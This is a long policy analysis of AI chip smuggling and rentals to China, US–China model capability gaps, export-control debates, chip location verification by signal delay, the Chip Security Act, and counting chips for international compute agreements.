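Licensed H200s have made little difference so far. Grunewald's figure of 40,000 includes only chips that entered mainland China after Washington agreed to the sales in December 2025. Nvidia probably sold more than twice as many licensed Hopper chips in a single quarter, which fits the August report that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a single $1.2 billion rental contract that gave Tencent access to almost as much computing power as Grunewald's 40,000 chips provide, through a Japanese cloud company's 15,000 B200s (about 37,500 H100e).

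Rented chips are hard to count even in the United States. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Center for Technology and Statecraft study, which found that about 13% of China's remote access to American chips comes from data centres on US soil, which the November rule doesn't cover. The study attributes most of this access to ByteDance. It projects that the company will be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips (about 150,000 H100e) by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000 chips. The top of that range is 20 times the bottom, so the estimate for one company's legal rentals from American firms is proportionally much more uncertain than Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling. Some of those chips may also serve TikTok's US business, in which ByteDance still has a stake, rather than Chinese AI development.

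The US government doesn't seem to have had a good count of rentals either. A US agency was still mapping them in August 2026, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Institute for Progress expected China's total computing power to reach 8.8 million H100 equivalents in 2027, including 2.8 million rented. Rentals would provide over 40% of the growth. The forecast came out before BIS restricted remote access, so it may now be too high.

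### How far behind are Chinese models?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models against American ones. In its latest estimate across several fields, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models.

CAISI's method resembles the scoring of a school exam. Each AI model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

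1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the test results, giving equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

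CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek itself estimated that it was three to six months behind American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). CAISI's figure is probably more reliable because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that were not public. A developer can tune a model to public tests, or train on their answers by accident.

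Other measures make the gap look very small. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), published by a state newspaper, gave about 3% in October. A percentage gap in test scores depends heavily on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro was three percentage points behind GPT-5.5 (97% to 100%) on a mathematics test that left little room for higher scores, but 34 points behind (44% to 78%) on a private software test.

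The gap also varies by skill. Kimi K3 beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding when Moonshot released it in July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the British and American testing institutes published hacking results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

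The British institute had separately estimated a gap of four to seven months in cyber skills for the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The newer estimate was based on two models, both Chinese. The Institute for Progress gives an overall lag of 6.5 months. Since then, US restrictions on chips and on copying American models have led some observers to expect a wider gap, of up to nine months according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026).

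### Too much efficiency or too much threat

The significance of an eight-month lag depends on how much hardware Chinese developers used. Bloomberg Intelligence attributes their progress partly to a leaner approach, while American companies spend heavily on plentiful Nvidia chips. This is surely partly true, since scarce hardware gives engineers a strong reason to economise. But an analyst who leaves out unrecorded chips will credit Chinese developers with more efficiency than they have.

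Suppose the analyst divides some measure of China's AI output by the 1.2 million H100e from lawful and domestic sources. If the true total was 1.9 million, the result overstates output per unit of computing power by 55%. At 2.8 million, it overstates it by 133%. If developers doubled their efficiency every year, an error of 55% would be worth more than seven months of progress, about as much as the whole gap that CAISI measured. (The doubling rate is only an illustration.)

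A much smaller number of missing chips can distort an assessment of a single developer. DeepSeek allegedly trained a model on thousands of smuggled Blackwells, a report that Nvidia called far-fetched. Suppose an analyst credits the company with 20,000 H100e when it also has 5,000 smuggled B200s, equivalent to another 12,500 H100e. The analyst would overstate the company's efficiency by 63%, even though the smuggled chips are less than 1% of China's total. A better national count wouldn't correct this error unless it also showed who had the chips.

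The price of using a model is weak evidence of how much computing power went into training it. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI had found DeepSeek's models behind on cost in 2025, so the company has probably improved. But these comparisons use the developer's prices for running a finished model, and a company can choose to sell at a loss.

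Chinese developers may also have learned from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The Institute for Progress considers this one of the main reasons China has stayed close to the United States in AI. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling a model made by Anthropic, and The Decoder says the weak cyber results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fit the accusation. China has rejected US accusations of malicious distillation. Hidden chips, distillation and better engineering can all produce the same test score, so an analyst who can't measure the first two can't tell how much is due to engineering.

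The opposite mistake is to assume the worst about every unknown. An official might take 1.6 million smuggled H100e as the likely figure, add the highest estimate of rentals, and treat the sum as if one developer or the military controlled it. The chips belong to many companies, which use a large share of them to serve customers. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) also argues that Chinese developers have goals other than matching the largest American models.

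Overestimating China's computing power could speed up the AI race between the United States and China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), a study of US technology controls, explains that Anthropic and others who want to limit the speed of AI development think the United States can accept limits only if China slows down too. If Washington believed that China had an extra million H100e, it would have less reason to accept them. China might then respond to faster American development by speeding up as well. The Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both countries as racing to build stronger models while voicing concern about the risks. Inflated chip counts could plausibly add to the pressure to race, but there is little direct evidence that they have.

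Undercounting could have the same effect. If Chinese companies seem to get similar results from very few chips, an American lead in hardware looks less useful, and US developers have more reason to hurry. An estimate that is cautious for one purpose may therefore not be cautious for another. An analyst who wants to know whether China could train a particular model should use the high end of the range, but one assessing China's efficiency should consider both ends.

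### Do the export controls work?

Those who argue that the controls still constrain China point first to the scale of American computing power. Smuggled chips were only about 3% of the world total at the end of 2025, and the Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has a 16-fold advantage in computing power for AI training. The think tank wants tighter controls on rentals, smuggling and licensed sales. Rhodium Group attributes a similar view to Anthropic and many of Washington's China hawks, who argue that the United States should use its lead in compute while it has one.

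Chinese demand for foreign hardware supports this view. CNAS (2025) found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China had been trained with Chinese chips. Buyers also wouldn't pay five or six times the US price for a B300 server if they could easily get enough good chips elsewhere.

Even 3% of the world total can be a lot of computing power. Epoch AI says its central estimate of 660,000 H100e was comparable to all the compute then held by xAI, a leading American developer. The smuggled chips were spread among many owners, but a few large installations would be enough to train competitive models. A 16-fold advantage in training compute has also produced a lead of only six to eight months, which suggests that restricting chips slows Chinese AI much less than it reduces China's supply of hardware.

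There is strong evidence that the controls leak. CNAS concluded that smuggling probably "significantly undermines" the policy, and *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes China's ability to get restricted chips as sustained and adaptive. Some critics accept that the controls reduce China's supply but think they leak too much to be worthwhile. Neither study shows that the controls' drawbacks outweigh their benefits, and CNAS treats better enforcement as urgent.

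The argument about cost comes mainly from Nvidia. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that "export control was a failure" (Dyos, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*, 2025). The company took a $4.5 billion loss on inventory after Washington restricted the H20 (Fortune, 2025). Huang also said that the controls had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50% (Tom's Hardware, *Export control was a failure*, 2025).

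Supporters of the controls can answer that lifting them might not bring the sales back, because Beijing has limited imports of the H20 and H200. Nvidia has also kept some of its Chinese demand through smuggling, since it was paid for the smuggled chips when it sold them to their first buyers.

A high estimate of smuggling can support either side of this argument. If smuggled chips made up 57% of the computing power in China, the existing controls were failing badly, but better enforcement could also have achieved more than if the share were 19%. Even perfect enforcement would probably not have reduced China's computing power by the full smuggled share, since some buyers would have rented computing power or bought Huawei chips instead.

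Huang also argues that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. "If they don't have enough Nvidia, they will use their own," he said in 2025, as quoted by PC Gamer. Huawei has since brought forward the release of one of its training chips by three quarters, to early 2027. Analysts expect Chinese companies to supply 90% of China's AI accelerator market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Parekh also sees Huawei as increasingly central now that Washington is restricting smuggled chips, rentals and distillation at once.

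China can be short of chips even if its own chipmakers hold a large share of the home market. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4% of the total computing power of those Nvidia ships worldwide, and that a shortage of advanced memory is the main obstacle to making more. Beijing has promoted Chinese chips even when American ones were legally available, so it would probably have pursued self-reliance without the controls, though more slowly. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* favours having Congress limit how far the president can loosen chip controls. It argues that this would also make tougher controls on chipmaking equipment less likely to start a dispute over rare earths.

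The complaints about leakage and about Chinese chipmaking partly undercut each other. The more easily Chinese companies can buy smuggled Nvidia chips, the less they need Huawei's. Stopping the smuggling would weaken the complaint about leakage but strengthen the one about chipmaking.

In the same month that Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the export controls a failure, he said there was no evidence of any chip diversion. Without smuggling, China's AI progress would have suggested that its developers could manage without restricted Nvidia chips, which would have made the controls look less useful. If chips were smuggled, as Huang now accepts, some of that progress may have depended on them.

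According to Rogelberg, Huang has also told the Senate that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them, and that remote access was "a feature of the last policy". If location makes so little difference, any assessment of what the controls have achieved should include the computing power that Chinese users rent remotely.

Rhodium Group has modelled how two policies would affect the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese companies. Under the first, the US government lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. Under the second, it strictly enforces limits on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives the 2030 ratio for each policy.

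| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Rentals through US cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in both columns. But if the strongest version of Huang's claim is right, Chinese production would grow quickly under strict enforcement and slowly otherwise. The ratio would then be 5 to 1 under either policy, and strict enforcement would have lost the United States revenue without giving it a larger lead in 2030. If enforcement had a smaller effect on Chinese production, it would still give the United States a larger lead.

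Rhodium Group expects a ratio of 12 to 1 in 2027 with strict enforcement and 7 to 1 with rentals. That difference would matter most if AI systems become able to build their own successors around then and the first country to reach that point gains a lasting lead. If the effects of such systems are gradual, as Huang and his allies expect, the 2030 ratio and the health of China's own chip industry matter more.

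## Ways to keep track of chips after they are sold

The strict enforcement in Rhodium Group's model would require the US government to know much more about where chips go after their first sale. Researchers have proposed several ways to find out, some using the chip itself and others using paperwork, inspectors or informants. Nearly all would work better on chips Nvidia has not yet sold than on those already in China.

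### Measuring distance by signal delay

Location verification means checking by technical means where a chip is after its sale. GPS is a poor way to do it, because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. It is also easy to fake, for as little as $200. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends measuring signal delay instead:

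1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The signature shows which chip sent the reply, and the random number prevents the chip's owner from preparing the reply in advance. The round-trip time sets a maximum distance to the chip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond (ms) and must go out and back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows a distance of at most 100 km. A reply in 5 ms puts the chip within 500 km of the landmark.

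Beijing is about 4,500 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 45 ms to answer a landmark in Singapore. Even a chip on Hainan, in the far south of China, would need about 20 ms. A regulator could therefore accept any reply within 5 ms as proof that the chip is not in China. Chips in Johor, just across the border from Singapore, should pass easily. Cables seldom run straight and network equipment adds delay, so chips in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, might not pass and would need a landmark there.

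A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one. IAPS used real network measurements to compare a chip in Tokyo with one in Shanghai, each replying to a landmark in Osaka. The Tokyo signal took 4.7 ms each way, which limits the distance to 933 km and rules out China. The Shanghai signal took 24.2 ms each way, which allows a distance of up to 4,848 km, more than three times the real one. That delay would show only that the chip might be in China.

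This helps the regulator, because a smuggler can delay a reply but can't make a signal travel faster than light. A smuggler could lease dark fibre (unused cable) to avoid congestion, or use laser or radio links, which carry signals about 50% faster than glass does. But a chip in Beijing would need about 30 ms to answer a request from Singapore. The margin is much smaller near the Chinese border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the border, so a chip there would have to reply within about 1.3 ms to show it was not in China, or 0.9 ms if the regulator allowed for the faster links. Signing the reply also takes time, and 3 ms of it would add 300 km to the possible distance.

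A small test suggests that measuring signal round-trip times can work in practice as a way to check a machine's location. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes testing a rented cloud machine's location against 11 false data centre sites around the world. The round-trip times ruled out nine of the false sites and were consistent with the true one. One of the 169 measuring points gave a physically impossible result because its own registered location was wrong, so a real system would also have to check the locations of its measuring points. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that engineers have also built a rudimentary version of this kind of location check for Nvidia's H100.

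The method works only if the chip's key stays secret, because anyone who copied the key could have a computer in Malaysia answer for a chip in Shenzhen. It also needs enough landmarks, probably several dozen worldwide, and attackers must not control them. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved a device's estimated position by about 700 km. Finally, the owner has to connect the chip and let it reply.

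The method does not work during shipping and storage, because a server in a box can't reply. In the Super Micro case, most of the servers allegedly went to China at that stage. A regulator could partly address this by setting a deadline for the first reply, such as 90 days after delivery, so that a buyer couldn't claim indefinitely that its servers were in storage.

Cost is not a serious obstacle to locating chips by signal delay. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is about the price of 500 H100s. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that signal delay, backed by physical inspections, is the most robust approach, but warns that the method's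 shortcomings have had too little attention.

Regulators also want to know who is using a chip, which its location doesn't reveal. A chip in Johor would pass every location test even if a Chinese company were renting it remotely from Beijing.

### Back doors, privacy and false alarms

Nvidia has campaigned against tracking requirements with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A back door is a hidden way into a device, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

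Measuring a chip's distance only requires the chip to sign a short message, which recent Nvidia chips can already do with their built-in security features. It doesn't require the power to switch the chip off or read its data. Still, it is reasonable to worry that stronger controls could follow. IAPS itself discusses "region locking", in which a chip slows down or stops working if nobody can verify its location. Any new software that answers messages from outside also has to be secure, or it could give hackers a way in.

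Supporters of the Chip Security Act, the main US bill on the subject, say it deals with this objection. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the law as requiring one. That would stop the Commerce Department from using the act to demand kill switches, but it would not stop Nvidia from adding them voluntarily or Congress from requiring them later.

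The privacy risk is fairly low for a single chip, because the landmark measures only a rough distance and doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. Records for thousands of chips are more sensitive, because a competitor could use them to work out how large an installation is and when it started running. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. If Nvidia ran them, it would be checking its own sales and might lose customers because of the results.

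False alarms could be a bigger practical problem, because chips fail, owners move them, and internet traffic takes indirect routes. IAPS notes that data took about 356 ms on average to travel from Seoul to Shanghai and back, as long as it took to reach Bratislava and return, though Bratislava is about nine times as far away.

Suppose that a million exported chips have the feature, that smugglers have taken 20,000 of them to China, and that 1% of the rest miss a check for innocent reasons. The system would flag 29,800 chips, and a third of these would be false alarms. An agency would waste much of its time investigating each one, and would do better to look at how many of each buyer's chips miss checks. If ten of a company's 1,000 chips do, they are probably broken or unplugged, but an inspector should visit if the number is 600.

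### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced versions of the act in May 2025. It covers US export classes 3A090 and 4A090, which include advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Later House versions gave companies more time and more ways to comply.

| Version | Deadline | Main terms |
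|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, May 2025 | 180 days | Location verification on covered chips; licence holders must report diversion or tampering; stronger protections to follow |
| House amendment, August 2025 | One year | Location verification before export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country; a duty on licence holders to notify Commerce |
| House committee text, March 2026 | One year | Commerce chooses a "chip security mechanism", which may be physical or technical |

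The Senate terms come from PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, and the August terms from an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2025).

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that signal delay is one of about four options in the committee text and that Commerce could choose periodic inspections instead. The text doesn't say that inspections must be random or at short notice, so a company might be able to prepare for them. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, but the Super Micro audits support the criticism, since the defendants allegedly had time to fill warehouses with dummy servers.

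Another option could also weaken the act. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft of the act, would let a company headquartered in the United States certify that all its chips are accounted for, once Commerce was satisfied that the company kept secure and continuous control of them. This makes sense for a large American cloud provider that runs its own data centres. But a Chinese-owned company based in California might also qualify, unless Commerce considered its parent company as well as the location of its headquarters.

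The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the first Super Micro indictment became public. wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* lists the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. Huizenga said in the committee's announcement that the bill had benefited from industry feedback and technical help from the administration.

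Supporters then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By July, the Senate's version was due to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Chow (2026) reported that month in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing had objected. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, agreed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

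The text of the defence bill, released on 8 December 2026, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote that week. The act was close to becoming law, but both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it. The bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and have Commerce require licences for remote access.

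The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, opposed the Chip Security Act in March, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the group but seems to have been more positive in private. Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had told him during technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster cosponsors the bill and said Nvidia had put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's product plans support his account.

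### Nvidia's own tracking

Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing location software that measures delays between its chips and its own servers. The software will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Nvidia presented it as an optional tool for managing data centre equipment. Honest operators may want it for that purpose, but because it is optional, smugglers would not install it.

In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to register with its Fleet Intelligence tracking system if they want to become official Nvidia partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. This gives companies a commercial reason to accept tracking, but it doesn't cover buyers who don't need partner status.

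Constantin's *Nvidia builds a white list* (2026) reports that in July Nvidia cut its list of approved Asian customers by more than half and introduced tougher checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. In late November, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to AFP's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) adds that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply with the new US rules.

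Halting shipments stops new diversion through those countries while the halt lasts, but it also cuts off honest customers. IAPS argues that better tracking could reduce the need for such broad restrictions, because the government has less reason to restrict a whole country when customers there can prove where their chips are.

### A register, and checks against it

A central register would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, so that inspectors could check whether the chips at a site match those recorded there. The seller would make the first entry, and each later owner would report a sale or a move. CNAS argues that BIS could start the register without a new law, by using its existing powers to require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership.

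This would supply the list of serial numbers that the Megaspeed audit needed. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's files currently record cumulative shipments, not what is on a site today, and that its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. BIS does require inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres in a special programme for trusted buyers.

A register will miss some sales, because a smuggler won't report a sale to China and foreign resellers may refuse to report at all. Serial numbers on labels are also unreliable, because someone with a hair dryer can move a label to a dummy, as the Super Micro case showed. The secret key inside a chip is much harder to move, so inspectors should have a sample of chips sign a message with their keys.

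Avellar and Grunewald suggest another check that doesn't require an inspector to travel. BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or trade office. If a company had diverted half its chips, five requests would have a 97% chance of including at least one missing chip. The requests shouldn't disrupt a data centre much, because operators already replace failed chips. In a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s, about five (0.45%) needed replacing each year.

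The deadline may be too generous, though. A flight from Hong Kong to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a well-organised smuggler could retrieve a chip from Shenzhen within two days. This would be much harder if a courier collected the chip from the registered address within a few hours. Newer systems may also be awkward to sample this way, because several processors can share one board.

Video inspections cost less than visits, but someone can stage the scene or generate the footage with AI. An auditor can reduce this risk by giving staff unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve in-person visits for risky exports and for sites that have failed another check, since BIS can't visit every site.

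Another proposal is for BIS to accredit private auditors, which it doesn't currently do. This would provide more inspectors, but if the inspected company chose and paid its auditor, the auditor would have a reason to be lenient. BIS could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself and repeating some of their checks.

### Resellers and informants

Resellers are hard to supervise because there are so many of them. Nvidia's chips pass through only a few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but these supply many small resellers around the world. CNAS recommends that chip companies strengthen their own checks and demand similar ones from distributors. A distributor could in turn refuse to supply a reseller that won't name its customers.

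US export law already applies to foreign resellers, on the principle that "the law follows the goods". BIS can fine a foreign company without another government's permission, but a shell company with no US assets may never pay. Prosecutors can put its owner on trial only after an arrest and, usually, extradition. CSET therefore proposes making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales, so that the record does not depend on every small reseller.

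Rewards could encourage people inside these companies to report smuggling. congressdocket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* describes a bill that would pay people who report export violations to BIS and protect them from retaliation. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026 (NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program*, 2026), and it then went to the House.

The model for rewarding people who report chip smuggling is a programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. It has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011, according to CNAS. At those rates, an informant in a case like that of Applied Materials, which was penalised $252 million, would receive between $25 million and $76 million. Few smugglers could afford to pay that much to everyone who knew about a large scheme. The plan to stage dummy servers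 for the August 2025 Super Micro audit, for example, called for about 100 people. Tips can also start investigations, as an anonymous one did in Singapore's Aperia case.

Informants can report old shipments, which makes them more useful than most technical measures for finding chips already in China. But a reward that depends on collecting a penalty is worth little if the smuggler is a foreign shell company that never pays, and informants in China might face serious personal risks.

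### BIS and foreign governments

BIS would have to act on all these leads with a small budget. In mid-2025 it had $191 million a year for all its work. CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million from just three reported cases, while BIS spent roughly $55 million on export enforcement in a year. The White House sought $313 million for BIS for 2026 and has requested $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald say that even $450 million would not fully close the gap, partly because the agency's technology is outdated.

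More money could still make a large difference to inspections. If a visit to each of the 85 large data centres in the New York Times analysis of Southeast Asia took one officer a week, two officers could cover them all in a year. Surprise visits and inspections of warehouses and smaller sites would require more staff, but the task would still be feasible. Tracing thousands of sales through resellers would be much harder.

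CNAS argues that a larger BIS budget would probably pay for itself through fines. The Applied Materials penalty alone exceeded BIS's 2025 budget. But fines normally go to the Treasury, so BIS still needs Congress to fund inspectors.

American officers also need permission to work in other countries, and those countries' laws differ.

**Singapore** has done the most in public. Its police joined BIS in checking Megaspeed, and its prosecutors brought the Aperia charges over transactions they valued at $390 million in 2025. The prosecutors relied on fraud law, which works when a buyer has lied to a supplier but may not when the supplier knew the truth.

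Malaysia has required a permit since July 2025 to export or transship advanced American AI chips. This lets the authorities act without proving fraud, but they have to notice the chips first, and a smuggler can declare them as ordinary computer parts.

**Taiwan** added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its control list in June 2025, so sales to them require export licences. It has no extradition treaty with the United States, so American prosecutors would depend on informal cooperation to bring back a suspect found there.

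Thailand has an extradition treaty, but its main export control law targets weapons of mass destruction and is poorly suited to commercial AI servers. This gap matters in practice because press reports link a company in Bangkok to the Super Micro case.

All four governments have reason to cooperate, since BIS has threatened tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia and Thailand also want data centre investment, some of it Chinese, so they may prefer to punish obvious smuggling without examining every tenant.

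### Chips already lost

If the Chip Security Act becomes law in December 2026 with the one-year deadline in the committee text, Commerce could wait until December 2027 to impose the tracking requirement. Smuggling at the pace Epoch AI estimated for 2025 would move another 480,000 H100e to China in that year. The requirement would then apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer, so it would miss smuggled chips already in China, whose owners will not seek permission to move or transfer them.

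Nvidia could probably add location checks to many existing chips through a software update, because the chips already have the necessary security features. But the owner has to install the update and let the chip respond to the checks. Someone who bought smuggled chips, gets no support from Nvidia and runs them on a private network has no reason to do either.

An update could still help estimate past smuggling if honest owners used it. Suppose Nvidia's records show 200,000 chips sold to buyers in Southeast Asia, and owners prove 170,000 of them are still there. At most 30,000 of these chips could be in China, and the records would show who bought them. Some of the 30,000 would instead be broken, in storage or in another permitted country. Still, an upper limit and a list of buyers to question would be better evidence than the dealer counts and assumed detection rates behind today's estimates.

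## Setting a baseline for an international limit on computing power

An international agreement to limit AI would need a baseline, which is a count of the chips that exist when the limit begins. Governments can't enforce a limit on computing power without first agreeing on that count. A list of missing chips and their first buyers would be enough to start an investigation, but not to set the baseline.

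No international agreement limits computing power, but researchers have proposed several kinds, and all of them require a count of existing chips. Without one, inspectors could not tell whether countries had cut their computing power by 50% or stayed under a cap. A pause on large training runs would leave the chips in place, but inspectors can only check the use of chips they know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that such checks depend on how much of the total stock is monitored, and leaves that question to other work. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) uses a modest agreement as its test case, in which the United States and China warn each other of large training runs. Even there, a joint secretariat compares reports of chip use with chip inventories.

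### Correct declarations and complete ones

Suppose a company declares 1,000 chips in one building and gives their serial numbers. Inspectors can visit and check a sample of the numbers. If the company has another 400 undeclared chips across town, every check on the first 1,000 will still succeed, because the declaration is correct but incomplete.

This distinction runs through the framework of Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They divide an inspector's job into four tasks:

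- confirm that owners used their declared computing power as they said they did
- confirm that those uses follow the rules
- confirm that known data centres have no large undeclared uses
- confirm that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could break the rules

The baseline depends on the fourth task. A country that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to notice, so the system is only about as effective as its weakest part. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching violations at declared sites but a 20% chance of finding hidden chips, a country that cheated carefully would have about a 20% chance of being caught.

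Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks: security features inside chips, devices that record network traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The technical layers work best on chips that inspectors can reach. To rule out hidden chips, these layers rely mainly on tracking each chip from factory to destruction, or on building chips and servers that block forbidden work. Neither method helps much with a chip smuggled in 2024. Baker and colleagues accept that existing chips would be a challenge, though they suggest that inspectors could retroactively confirm the locations and owners of many of them. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence can expose old chips as well as new ones, but nobody knows how reliably.

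It is also harder to prove that a declaration is complete than that its entries are correct. Finding one hidden server disproves a claim that there are none, but a hundred inspections that find nothing don't prove it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists this unequal burden of proof among the main difficulties of checking AI agreements.

### How the proposals would build the count

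Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method that needs no new technology. Countries report which data centres hold AI chips and keep a central register of the chips, and inspectors check a random sample of those listed. Cameras and exit checks then make sure the chips don't leave. They consider this feasible today but politically difficult, because it requires so much access. As far as they know, nobody has centrally tracked the millions of chips that already exist.

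Inspectors would count chips rather than data centres, because most data centres contain no AI chips and developers may become able to train one model across many small sites. Advanced chips also come from fewer than 20 plants, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, says that TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could therefore start with the number of chips ever made, subtract those that owners can prove they destroyed, and compare the result with the number declared to find how many are missing.

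The number of chips left unaccounted for could be large. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced can be traced to an owner, and that around a million may stay unaccounted for. That would be only 5% of production, but more than twice Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled to China by the end of 2025.

The most detailed plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. To make the ban enforceable, it would require any group of chips with more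 computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

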